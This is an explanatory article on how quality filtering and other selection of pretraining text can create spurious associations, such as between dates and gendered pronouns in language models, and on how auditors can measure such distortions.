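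Quality classifiers may also improve benchmark scores partly by selecting pages that look like benchmarks. *Gaperon* (2025) hid 35 benchmark documents in a large web corpus and had four classifiers rank everything. The classifiers known for producing better models from the same amount of data also tended to rank the hidden documents higher. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) applied GPT-3's filtering method at several levels of strictness, with the same amount of training text each time, and found that aggressive filtering made models worse at various tasks.

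### What raises a score

A classifier can use any feature that separates the reference text from the web, even one that doesn't measure quality. Documents in OpenOrca are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on OpenOrca preferred short pages. This preference remained when the researchers changed which OpenOrca documents they used, based on length, and disappeared only when they also picked web examples of similar length. The effect of length also depends on the reference text. A classifier trained on KnowledgePile did not prefer short pages, and a copy of GPT-3's filter preferred long ones.

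Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured the effect of style by changing it. They took 100,000 random web pages and had a language model rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. Three educational classifiers then scored both versions:

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Increase |
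|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

About 5% to 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, passed a threshold of 3 only after being rewritten in the new style. That is a large share for a filter that keeps about 9% of its input. Both versions come from the same page, so differences in subject or author cannot explain the result. But the rewriting may also have removed clutter or made some explanations clearer, which a good quality filter should score higher, and it may have introduced errors.

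Quality scores also vary by subject. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted pages into 26 subject areas and found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave science some of the highest scores. Rewriting the pages raised the average score in every area.

Part of the problem may be the marks that the classifiers are trained to imitate. Human annotators marked 100 pages using the same instructions as the labelling model, and their marks averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. This figure probably doesn't apply to ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting. The annotators were also students, not teachers.

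Concern about whose style such filters favor goes back to *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), which rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, after adjusting for length and pronouns. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

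Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas also scored higher. Each difference was modest. For example, a doubling of local house prices was associated with a one-point rise when the other factors were held constant. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained 14% of the variation between schools. OpenAI had not released the filter it used for GPT-3's corpus, so the study could not show exactly how that filter treated such writing.

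Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with other standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources had about the same distribution of scores. The filter scored English-language exam essays only slightly higher when they had better marks, and the essay question predicted the score much better than the mark did. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored worse than non-fiction. The news result suggests that the filter would leave the share of unreliable articles roughly unchanged. It doesn't rule out a distorted association, since the filter could favour reliable articles in one style and unreliable ones in another.

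Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) show in *Unlocking Latent Value* that a single score combining many features can place valuable training text below a typical cut-off. They used three classifiers to sort a web corpus into 200 quality levels, then looked below the top level for pages whose information would stay useful for a long time, such as explanations of scientific laws. Models trained on such pages from the next nine levels did better at reasoning and coding than models trained on the whole top level.

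### How one score can link two traits

Encyclopedic style and scientific subjects both raise a page's score, so the score is a collider:

encyclopedic style → score ← scientific subject

Selecting pages by their score can therefore associate style with subject. None of these studies reports pass rates for each combination of style and subject, so the cross ratios in this part are calculated from assumed numbers.

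A logistic classifier adds up points for a page's features and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

For an ideal classifier, z is the natural logarithm of r, so a trait worth 2 points multiplies the ratio by e², or about 7.4. Suppose encyclopedic style and a scientific subject are each worth 2 points, and a page with neither has a total of −6. Suppose also that the filter keeps pages at random, with a probability equal to their score. The pass rate is then 0.25% for pages with neither trait, 1.8% for pages with one and 11.9% for pages with both. The cross ratio is:

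(0.00247 × 0.1192) / (0.0180 × 0.0180) = 0.91

If a page with neither trait instead scores −1, the pass rates are 27%, 73% and 95%, and the cross ratio is 0.48. At low scores, s is almost equal to e^z, so each trait multiplies the pass rate by about the same factor whether or not the other is present. At higher scores, a page with one trait is already likely to pass, so the second trait raises its pass rate by a smaller factor. The cross ratio reaches its lowest value, 0.42, at a baseline of −2, and rises back towards one at higher baselines because nearly every page passes.

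Lucy and colleagues found that classifiers of this type give most web pages low scores, so the −6 case is probably more typical. Suppose half of all pages are encyclopedic, half are scientific, and the two traits are unrelated. The filter would then keep 4% of pages. Among those, 87% of the encyclopedic pages and 88% of the others would be scientific. Such a filter greatly changes the make-up of the corpus but barely changes the association between the two traits.

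The result can be very different with a hard cut-off. If nothing but the two traits affected the score, and the cut-off fell between pages with neither and pages with one, every kept page without one trait would have the other. This is the case of the two coins and the bell. In practice many other features also move the total. Suppose these add a random amount with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, unrelated to style or subject, and that the filter keeps every page with a total above zero. The cross ratio then depends on how much of the variation in the total comes from the two traits:

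| Filter | Cross ratio, baseline −6 | Cross ratio, baseline −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, probability equal to score | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Cut-off, traits explain 67% of variation | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Cut-off, traits explain 33% | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Cut-off, traits explain 5% | 0.92 | 0.94 |

With a baseline of −6, the cut-off in the 33% row keeps 5% of pages, about as many as random keeping does. Among the pages it keeps, however, 87% of the encyclopedic ones and 94% of the others are scientific, so a model could learn that a chatty page is more likely to be about science. A page with neither trait passes only if its other features raise its score a lot, which is rare under a normal distribution. Adding one trait therefore multiplies that page's chance of passing by 17, while adding the second multiplies it by only 7. With random keeping, the two factors are 7.3 and 6.6.

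Real filters may fall anywhere between the last two rows. Among opinion pieces in the high-school newspapers, topic, pronouns and length explained about a third of the variation in scores. In Lucy and colleagues' much broader sample of websites, a similar set of features explained at most 12%. Most pairs of traits probably explain less than either set of features, which would put their cross ratios near one. Pass rates also depend on the shape of the remaining variation. If the other features followed a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 1.8 rather than a normal distribution, a hard cut-off would give exactly the same pass rates as random keeping.

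GPT-3's random rule can also push the association in the opposite direction. With The Pile's setting and a baseline of −6, the pass rates are 12.5% for pages with neither trait, 12.8% for pages with one and 15.0% for pages with both. One trait barely raises the pass rate above the 12.5% minimum, but two raise it noticeably, so the cross ratio is 1.14. With a baseline of −1, the cross ratio is 0.70. Knowing that a classifier rewards both traits is therefore not enough to predict the direction of the distortion, which also depends on the rule that turns scores into decisions.

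Ranking pages separately within each topic, as the developers of Olmo 3 did, would avoid the distortion in this example. Scientific pages would be ranked only against other scientific pages, so their extra 2 points would give them no advantage, and style would have the same effect on a page's chance of selection in every subject. The method would not prevent distortion of associations between traits that both vary within a topic, such as style and accuracy.

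Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment could provide some of the missing measurements. They scored original and rewritten pages in each of 26 subject areas. For any two subjects, counting how many original and rewritten pages pass the threshold would give all four pass rates, one for each combination of style and subject.

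## How a model learns an association made by selection

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its corpus, however the corpus came about. Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that begin "In 1850," and continue with "he" or "she", and 80% of them continue with "he". If a model gives "he" a probability of q and "she" the rest, its average loss on these sentences is:

−0.8 × log(q) − 0.2 × log(1 − q)

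The slope of this curve is −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.8. Any other q gives a higher loss, so the best prediction is the share in the corpus, even though about half of the people alive in 1850 were female.

The same reasoning applies to every input and every possible next token. As *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sets out, the average loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero only if they are identical. For a selected corpus:

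average loss = constant + average divergence between P(Y | X, S = 1) and the model's P(Y | X)

Training cannot change the constant, so it moves the model towards P(Y | X, S = 1). Real models only approximate this distribution because their size and training text are limited. *Know When You're Wrong* adds that a model trained this way gives reliable probabilities when its data represent the task. A selected corpus may not represent the task.

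The loss also does not reward a model for distinguishing associations created by selection from associations that hold in the world. Suppose two towns have one newspaper each. In the first, there are as many girls as boys, but the paper writes about boys four times as often. In the second, boys outnumber girls four to one because of a boarding school, and the paper writes about every child equally often. If the two papers print the same sentences, two models trained on them in the same way will be identical, but only the first will misrepresent the ratio of boys to girls in its town.

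Longer texts can contain more clues about selection. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, selection can be identified from the pattern of dependences in a sequence, even if the variables also have hidden common causes. Some writers also discuss selection, for example by complaining that newspapers ignore girls, and a model could use such text to answer a question about news coverage. But these clues don't change which prediction has the lowest loss after "In 1850,".

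### Unspecified tasks

McMilin argues that such associations are likely to affect a model's output when a task is unspecified, meaning that the input contains no cause of the right answer. Choosing between "he" and "she" in "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" is an example, because nothing in the sentence depends on the person's gender. M-bias can still make the date a clue to gender within the corpus, and a model can use that clue.

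The date matters much less if the sentence states the person's gender. When a blank refers to "the girl", favouring texts about boys leaves fewer such sentences in the corpus, but "she" is still the right pronoun in nearly all of them. In Kenah's terms, selection no longer depends on Y once X is known.

Researchers more often study shortcuts, where the input contains a cause of the answer but a model relies on an easier clue. McMilin describes associations made by selection as a "method of last resort" for inputs that contain nothing better. Models in the GPT family probably receive many such inputs during training, because they predict each token only from the tokens before it, and the first words of a document often contain little information about who it will describe.

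A simulation with five variables illustrates the idea. G stands for gender, W for something unrelated to gender such as the date, X for the text and Y for the pronoun. All are continuous numbers for simplicity, and each "noise" is a separate random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

- G = 10 × noise
- W = 5 × noise
- S = 1 if W + G + noise is greater than 20, and 0 otherwise
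- X = W + γG + noise
- Y = γX + G + noise

Setting γ to 0 makes the task unspecified, because X then contains nothing about G and has no effect on Y. Setting it to 1 makes the task well specified. McMilin reports that selection keeps about 5% of cases (the equations give slightly under 4%). McMilin presents the results as plots, but the equations also determine the slope of the best straight line for predicting Y from X, and the correlation between the two:

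| | Slope, all cases | Slope, selected cases | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, selected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified (γ = 0) | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.66 |
| Well specified (γ = 1) | 1.79 | 1.76 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

Selection creates a strong association in the unspecified task and barely changes the slope in the well-specified one. The second result depends on the chosen numbers. With γ = 1, X is almost the same sum that determines selection, so selecting cases is nearly the same as selecting on X, which leaves P(Y | X) intact. If X contained only half of G (X = W + 0.5G + noise) and Y were still X + G + noise, selection would cut the slope from 1.98 to 0.84. An input that contains a cause of the answer therefore doesn't always protect the prediction, but it does if it leaves little doubt about the answer, as "the girl" does.

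### Dates, countries and forums

In *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, McMilin (2022) looked for such associations in the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. These models learn by filling in blanks, so they can complete "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" without further instructions. Other sentences replaced the date with a country or added the name of a subreddit, a forum on Reddit. The sentences mentioned childhood, adolescence and adulthood but not old age, because many countries have more elderly women than elderly men.

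For each sentence, McMilin added up the probabilities of the female words among the model's five likeliest answers, and did the same for the male words. The dates ran from 1801 to 2011. The countries were the bottom ten and then the top ten in the World Economic Forum's 2021 ranking of gender equality. The subreddits ran from those with the smallest share of female commenters to those with the largest. This table gives the correlation between each probability and the position on the list:

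| List | Model | Female words | Male words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | BERT | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| Dates | RoBERTa | 0.76 | −0.29 |
| Countries | BERT | 0.48 | −0.70 |
| Countries | RoBERTa | 0.72 | −0.53 |
| Subreddits | BERT | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Subreddits | RoBERTa | 0.34 | −0.30 |

Correlations measure how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. From Afghanistan at one end of the list to Iceland at the other, the fitted probability of female words rose by about 7 percentage points in BERT and 5 in RoBERTa.

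With later dates, female words became more likely, but male words became only slightly less likely. One reason is that both models gave gendered words a higher total probability for dates after 2000. Part of the rise in "she" may therefore come from this overall increase rather than from a larger female share of the pronouns.

McMilin tested how strong the association could be by further training smaller versions of BERT on about 105,000 Wikipedia biographies, hiding words such as "she" and "husband" for the models to predict. The correlation for female words rose to 0.93, even when the biographies were given without separate birth dates. Biographies are evidently enough to teach a model the association, but this does not show that BERT originally learned it from them.

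The subreddit test was meant to compare a model whose training data had undergone the relevant selection with one whose data had not. RoBERTa's training data included OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, but BERT's did not. As McMilin expected, only RoBERTa showed an association. This is weak evidence that selection caused it, because RoBERTa was also trained on other data that BERT lacked, and OpenWebText contains the linked pages rather than the forums' own discussions. McMilin also acknowledges that some subreddit names, such as "nfl", suggest a gender without any selection.

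*Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) increased the number of sentences to 60 for each date or country and found no obvious difference between the base and large versions of the two models. The 2024 study used 30 dates and 20 countries, for a total of 3,000 sentences. McMilin's conference version tested models up to GPT-3.5, and an extended version added models up to GPT-4 Turbo Preview. The BERT and GPT families generally showed similar associations.

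Model size had little effect on the slopes, even though the largest model was more than 1,000 times the size of the smallest. Later stages of training had a larger effect, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. McMilin suggests that the relatively small data sets used in these stages may be responsible. Two other families, BART and UL2, had the smallest slopes, but they gave gendered pronouns such low probabilities that their results are hard to interpret.

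### Detecting an unspecified task

A system could avoid guessing gender by always writing "they", but this would sometimes discard information. In "The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination", the blank refers to the man. In "The doctor told the man that ___ would be on vacation next week", it refers to the doctor, whose gender is unknown.

McMilin's detector uses the date association to distinguish such cases. It puts an early date in front of the sentence, then a late one, and measures how much the model's pronoun probabilities change. It takes a change of more than half a percentage point as a sign that the task is unspecified. With RoBERTa-large, changing the date shifted the probability by 14 percentage points in the vacation sentence and 0.1 percentage points in the vaccination sentence.

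The full test used 480 sentences adapted from Winogender, a benchmark about people in various occupations, and 144 simplified sentences that mention only one person. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unspecified sentences that the detector flags and the share of well-specified sentences that it does not flag. Guessing would score 50%.

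| Model | Full sentences | Simplified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 84% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 after supervised fine-tuning | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 after RLHF | 73% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 70% | 86% |

The paper's headline figure of at least 84% applies to the better of the two sets for four of these models. Across all 14 models, only 5 of the 28 results reach 84%. McMilin did not tune the threshold, so some of the other results could probably improve. GPT-4 never wrongly flagged a full sentence, but it flagged only 24% of the unspecified ones. McMilin suggests that newer models score lower on the benchmark because their training data may have included it.

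When the detector works, it supports the claim that dates affect pronouns mainly where the text leaves gender open. It doesn't show where the association between dates and pronouns came from, because it would work equally well if that association had nothing to do with selection.

### Other explanations for the association

McMilin assumed the causal diagram and did not inspect the training corpora. The diagram predicts that "she" becomes more likely with later dates and in countries with more gender equality. The models' answers fit this prediction, but several other mechanisms could produce a similar pattern.

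Changes in how people write could also link a date to a pronoun, without any selection of who gets written about. Older prose often uses "he" for a person of either sex, and a date in the prompt might lead a model to imitate that period's prose. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) found that models pick up differences between periods when they train on books from a single decade. After training on books from the 1950s, Llama 3 depicted chief executives as men in 60% of its responses and as women in 8%. With books from the 2010s, the figures were 42% and 22%. These books reflect who ran companies as well as how authors wrote, and the experiment does not separate the two.

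A model could also reach "he" through other words. It may associate 1850 with soldiers and senators, who were nearly all men, even if the corpus did not directly link the date to the pronoun. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, found that a stereotyped object can affect the pronoun a model predicts even when the person in the sentence is merely near it. They compared sentences such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" with neutral versions. In four models without later training, walking past a stereotyped place or object nearly doubled the odds of the matching pronoun on average. Measured in log-odds, this was about 80% of the effect of engaging with it. Dates and country names could work in the same way.

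The wording of McMilin's prompts may have affected the results for GPT models, because all three prompts mention a "gendered pronoun". In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested six models with and without such references to gender. On a scale from 0 (identical pronoun probabilities) to 1 (completely different ones), the wording made a difference of around 0.6 in most of the models. These references generally made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. This effect cannot explain the whole association, because McMilin used the same wording for every date, and BERT and RoBERTa needed no prompt. It could still change the size of the slope, particularly in models trained to follow instructions.

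McMilin's way of measuring the association also has limits. The correlations were computed from positions on a list, not from years or equality scores. This matters little for dates if the years are evenly spaced, but for countries it treats neighbouring ranks as equally far apart. Leaving out every country between the bottom ten and the top ten also tends to make a correlation look stronger. The two groups differ in wealth and in how often they appear in news about war, so comparing Rwanda and Namibia, both in the top ten, with Mali and Chad would be a better test of whether gender equality matters.

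Counting pronouns in the corpus would help separate these explanations. If "she" is no rarer after early dates than after late ones in comparable sentences, the model must predict "he" for some other reason. If it is rarer, researchers could compare recent texts about 1850 with texts written in 1850. In recent texts, "she" should still be rarer after early dates if the difference comes from who gets written about, but the difference should mostly disappear if it comes from older writers' use of "he". Researchers would then need a fuller record of people from each period to show that coverage differed by gender, as the earlier figures on Wikipedia biographies suggest. Retraining a model on text with the association removed would test whether the association causes the model's behaviour.

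### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the date and country tests on models from 2025 or 2026, but several studies test parts of the account. The closest is *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), in which Kumar, Flint and colleagues had five open models choose a pronoun in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair". They then added a sentence in front that used "his" or "her" for the customer and so gave no information about the mechanic.

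In all five models, a female pronoun for the customer made a female pronoun for the mechanic more likely. In most models, the customer's pronoun predicted the model's choice of pronoun better than stereotypes about the person it referred to. Unrelated sentences without pronouns generally had smaller effects. These results fit the idea that models rely on irrelevant features when the input doesn't specify gender. But the irrelevant feature here is a word in the prompt, and a tendency to repeat or match nearby pronouns could produce this effect without any selection in the corpus.

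A test in German suggests that a model's default gender need not reflect its training text. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), eight models wrote about a person the prompt did not link to any stereotype. Four wrote mostly about women, and Claude did so 93% of the time. Grammar also influenced the choice. GPT-4o and two other models matched the person's gender to the grammatical gender in the prompt about 80% of the time, although grammatical gender in German often does not indicate a person's sex.

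However, a developer's later training could make "she" more likely at every date without removing the difference between 1850 and 2000. So McMilin's results for later training stages are compatible with models mostly writing about women.

Those results are harder to reconcile with *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which examined more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. Stereotyped preferences appeared early and then stayed roughly stable. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the increase came within the first 7% of pretraining, and later training changed the overall level little.

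The difference may come from what each study measured. Yahia and colleagues counted how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, regardless of the margin. McMilin measured changes in probability, which can grow without changing which word the model prefers. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 40% for an early date and 60% for a late one, and later training makes it more confident by doubling the log-odds. The probabilities become 31% and 69%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 38, but the model still prefers "he" for the early date and "she" for the late one. The two studies also tested different associations, which may itself explain the difference.

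Yahia and colleagues also counted how often the words in each stereotype occurred together in samples of two models' training text. Models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly if its words occurred together more often. This relationship was absent before training and appeared within about 2,000 training steps. This is evidence that models learn associations from their corpora early in training, whether or not selection created those associations. This kind of check is missing for dates, but both corpora are public, so researchers could run it on dates and pronouns.

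The study also has some bearing on McMilin's Reddit comparison. Removing Reddit text from a corpus brought models' gender scores closer to neutral on two benchmarks, but moved their race scores in opposite directions. The effect may be partly due to chance, since overall scores on one of the benchmarks varied by nearly 4 percentage points in a set of smaller models that differed only in their random starting point and data order.

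### When the association improves predictions

As with the COVID-19 test records, an association made by selection can help if new cases are selected the same way as the training data. McMilin gives the example of guessing the gender of someone born in 1801. For a random person, knowing the date makes a guess no better than a coin toss. If the person has a Wikipedia page, it makes sense to consider who gets one.

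Suppose that women are half of the people born in 1801 but 20% of those with biographies. The table gives the average loss in bits for a model that has learned the 20% figure and for one that always gives both genders equal probability:

| Cases in use | Model with 20% women | Model with 50% women |
|---|---|---|
| People with biographies | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Everyone born in 1801 | 1.32 | 1.00 |

A developer who removed the association would make the model worse at completing biographies and better at answering questions about people in general.

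The two selections don't have to be identical. Write U = 1 for the event that a case comes up when people use the model. The learned P(Y | X, S = 1) is right for those cases if, for every X and Y:

P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1 | X) = P(U = 1 | X, Y) / P(U = 1 | X)

For any given input, both selections must favour the possible answers in the same proportions, but they can differ in how strict they are and in how often each input appears. A tool for writing about the nineteenth century could therefore use the association even if most of the training biographies were about later people. The condition fails if editors start to cover more women from that century, even if the tool and its users stay the same.

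Developers usually measure a model's loss on text held back from the corpus. That text has gone through the same selection, so the misleading association holds there too. A model that has learned the association will score better than one that has not, and the test will not reveal that the association may fail in other uses.

Users often don't make clear which population they mean. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They put the same questions to eight models, including GPT-5.1, and had the models write scripts and other media about a person in each role. When asked directly, the five general-purpose models came close to the local survey answers, with an average correlation of 0.81. In the scripts,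 where the prompt didn't specify the person's gender, the eight models' choices shifted towards men by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 to 2. This brought the share of men close to that in film and television, about 75%.

The models had evidently learned something about who does these jobs, but did not fully use it when writing fiction. Imitation of existing media would explain this, although the researchers compared the scripts with studies of film and television, not with the models' training text. Part of the shift comes from the scoring, since a character in a script usually has to be one gender, while "equally" is a possible survey answer. When the researchers put both on the same three-point scale, about three quarters of the shift remained. With English prompts, the shift was much smaller outside the United States and was not statistically significant there.

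The male default may be an accurate prediction for someone who wants a typical film script, but it is wrong for someone who wants characters to reflect the people who do these jobs in Kenya. McMilin argues that when the selection does not match the use, reweighting what the model has learned about gender from neutral text would work only with a weight of zero, because the selected text alone does not determine the original relationship. A system could then write "they" or choose at random, as long as it can tell which sentences leave the gender open.

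## Detecting associations made by selection

Detecting a distorted association depends mostly on whether the rejected text still exists. A filtered corpus is a nested sample, meaning that auditors can also examine the larger set it came from, in this case the raw crawl. They have no larger set to compare the crawl itself with, because nobody has a copy of the text that people never wrote, never published or took down before the crawl.

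Even with a nested sample, researchers may lack a measurement they need to study selection. When Griffith and colleagues examined UK Biobank in 2020, 1,410 of its 486,967 participants had COVID-19 test data. Of 2,556 characteristics, 811 were associated with having been tested, including frailty and air pollution. But nobody knew which untested participants had the virus, so the researchers could not calculate how infection affected testing. Filter audits are easier in this respect because an auditor can read and label the rejected pages.

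### Auditing a filter

To measure how a filter changes the association between two yes-or-no properties, an auditor can:

1. Draw a random sample of raw pages.
2. Label both properties on every page, without knowing which pages the filter keeps.
3. Run the filter, and count the pages that went in (n) and the pages that came out (k) for each of the four combinations of properties.
4. Divide each k by its n to get the four pass rates, and calculate their cross ratio.

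The cross ratio also needs an uncertainty interval. If the pages are independent, the standard error of its natural logarithm is approximately:

√(sum of (1/k − 1/n) over the four combinations)

The ends of a 95% interval are the cross ratio divided and multiplied by e raised to 1.96 times this standard error. The earlier filter that kept 125, 1,125, 1,125 and 2,125 pages from four groups of 2,500 had a cross ratio of 0.21. Its standard error is 0.093, so the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.25. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 125 surviving pages with neither property.

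Small counts are a serious problem when the filter is strict. The full DCLM-Baseline pipeline keeps only 2.1% of the text in a raw crawl, according to Mohri and colleagues. Suppose an auditor labels 100,000 raw pages, of which 1% are in some dialect, and half of the dialect pages and half of the others are about law. If the filter keeps 2% of every kind of page, only 10 dialect pages about law and 10 about other subjects survive. The interval around a cross ratio of 1 then runs from 0.42 to 2.4, so the auditor could easily miss a doubling of the ratio.

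Because the cross ratio doesn't depend on how common each combination is, the auditor can oversample the rare ones. With 5,000 raw pages of each combination, the audit needs only 20,000 pages, and the interval shrinks to between 0.68 and 1.5. The pages within each combination must still be chosen at random, without regard to the filter's decision.

The auditor should then repeat the count for each stage, using the pages that reached that stage as the new n. If the same pages go through the whole chain, the product of the stages' cross ratios equals the overall cross ratio, which gives a check on the arithmetic. A small sample contains fewer duplicates than the full crawl, as Mohri and colleagues note, so for duplicate removal the auditor has to remove duplicates from the full crawl and then look up which sampled pages were kept.

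Tools for labelling pages at this scale already exist. Wettig and colleagues built two small classifiers that sort pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. They trained both to imitate a much larger language model's labels, and released them with a labelled corpus. Topic and format were almost unrelated in that corpus. Their normalized mutual information, which is 0 for independent labels and 1 for labels that determine each other, was about 0.10. But Wettig and colleagues had already filtered the corpus with page rules and removed duplicates, so this figure describes only the pages that remained. An audit would have to run the same classifiers on the raw crawl.

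There are 576 topic-format pairs. Even if a filter distorted none of them, about 29 would have a 95% interval that excluded 1 by chance. An auditor who searches all the pairs should therefore confirm any striking result on a fresh sample.

### An audit of captioned pictures

One published audit comes close to this procedure, although it covers captioned pictures instead of web pages. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined a filter that keeps the 30% of picture-caption pairs with the highest scores from CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches its picture. They used face-recognition software to estimate gender and age in about 11,000 pictures that showed a single face.

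Pictures labelled male had a pass rate 3.8 percentage points higher than pictures labelled female, but the direction of the gap depended on age. Among the young, pictures labelled female passed the filter more often, while above the age of 20 those labelled male did. The cross ratio between being female and being older is therefore below one. In the raw data, women already outnumbered men among the young and men outnumbered women at older ages, so the filter strengthened an existing association between women and youth. An audit of gender alone would have shown only that pictures labelled female passed less often overall.

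For each common word, Hong and colleagues also compared the pass rates of captions that mention women and captions that mention men. Captions containing "career" or "technology" were more likely to pass if they mentioned men, and those containing "queen" or "valentines" if they mentioned women. These results are less certain, because the researchers picked the 20 words with the widest gap in each direction and included words with as few as 100 captions. Among words with 50 captions about each gender, about half of which pass, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 20 percentage points for roughly one word in twenty.

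### Errors in the labels

Hong and colleagues dropped "black" and "white" from their analysis of identity words after reading a sample of captions and finding that the words mostly described clothes. Counting such uses as references to identity can hide a distortion or create one.

Random labelling errors tend to hide distortions. In the earlier example, the filter had pass rates of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.85. If there are equal numbers of pages of each kind and the accuracy label is wrong for a random 20% of pages, each labelled group mixes accurate and inaccurate pages, so its pass rate falls between the pass rates of the two. This raises the measured cross ratio from 0.21 to 0.51.

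Errors in one label can distort the measured cross ratio if they depend on the other property. Suppose a filter keeps 20% of dialect pages and 80% of mainstream ones, whatever their subject, so that its true cross ratio is one. Suppose also that the dialect labels are right on law pages, but that half of the music pages labelled as dialect are really mainstream. The filter will then appear to keep 50% of dialect pages about music and 20% of those about law, and the measured cross ratio between dialect and music will be 2.5. This could happen, since a dialect classifier trained on tweets often mistook lists of rappers' names for African American English.

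The auditor should therefore have people check a random sample of labels for each of the four combinations, among both kept and rejected pages. People also disagree with each other. In the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, two annotators decided whether they would remove each of 500 sentences and agreed on 85% of them. They would have agreed on about 72% by chance, because both wanted to keep most sentences.

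Pages from one website also resemble each other, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. Stranisci and colleagues faced a similar problem when they measured how often filters agreed about sentences, and they repeatedly resampled whole documents instead of single sentences. An audit of pages could resample whole websites.

### Comparing a corpus with outside statistics

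The auditor needs another source that describes the target population to detect associations made by writing, publishing and crawling, preferably one that records both properties together. Suppose official statistics show that 90% of nurses and 50% of doctors are women, an odds ratio of 9. If 95% of the nurses and 40% of the doctors in a corpus are women, the corpus odds ratio is 28.5. Dividing 28.5 by 9 gives a cross ratio of 3.2, which measures the combined effect of all the stages between the population and the corpus.

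Such a comparison mixes the effect of selection with differences in what the two sources count. Official statistics count each doctor once, while a corpus may mention one famous doctor ten thousand times. The corpus may also include doctors who retired decades ago and fictional nurses.

Outside sources often give only averages, such as the share of women and the share of doctors. If these differ from the averages in the corpus, some selection has taken place, but an association may be distorted even if they match. According to Griffith and colleagues, this can happen because an unmeasured factor affects selection, or because two factors interact in a way that leaves each average unchanged. The earlier filter that kept 20% of pages with both properties or neither, and 80% of the rest, is an example of such an interaction.

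Known averages can still narrow the range of possible answers, as Tudball, Hughes and colleagues (2022) show in *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias*. They start from the fact that unseen cases could all have a property or all lack it. If 2% of events reach the corpus and 90% of those are violent, the share of all events that are violent could be anywhere from 1.8% to 99.8%. To get a useful range, a researcher has to assume a limit on how much events differ in their chance of reaching the corpus, then discard every combination of chances that contradicts the known averages.

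An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose a corpus contains four kinds of text in equal numbers: those with both of two properties, those with only the first, those with only the second, and those with neither. The odds ratio in the corpus is one. If no kind of text is more than four times as likely to be recorded as any other, the odds ratio in the population could be anything from 1/16 to 16. But if a census shows that 70% of the population has the first property and 70% has the second, only odds ratios between 2.6 and 4.6 fit both the census and the fourfold limit, so the properties must be positively associated in the population.

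That conclusion depends heavily on the limit of four. If some texts could be ten times as likely to be recorded as others, the possible range would be 0.30 to 37, which again includes no association. Outside statistics also have errors. In a deliberately simple example by Tudball and colleagues, a method that ignored such errors gave "95%" intervals that contained the right answer only about 70% of the time.

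### How strong selection would have to be

Another approach is to calculate how strong selection would have to be to explain an association. Louisa Smith and Tyler VanderWeele published a widely used version in 2019. Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum (2025) set out its mathematics in *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias*. Their aim is to measure cause and effect, but the part that deals with selection also works for plain associations.

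Suppose that 40% of musicians with online biographies are divorced, compared with 20% of other people with biographies. Fame might explain this if it makes people more likely both to divorce and to have a biography. The method needs two numbers for each group:

- x is the highest divorce rate at any level of fame, divided by the lowest.
- y measures how much fame differs between people with and without biographies. It is the largest ratio between a level's share in one of these sets of people and its share in the other.

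For musicians, y compares people with biographies to people without them. For the other group, the comparison runs the other way. These numbers give a bias factor for each group:

B = xy / (x + y − 1)

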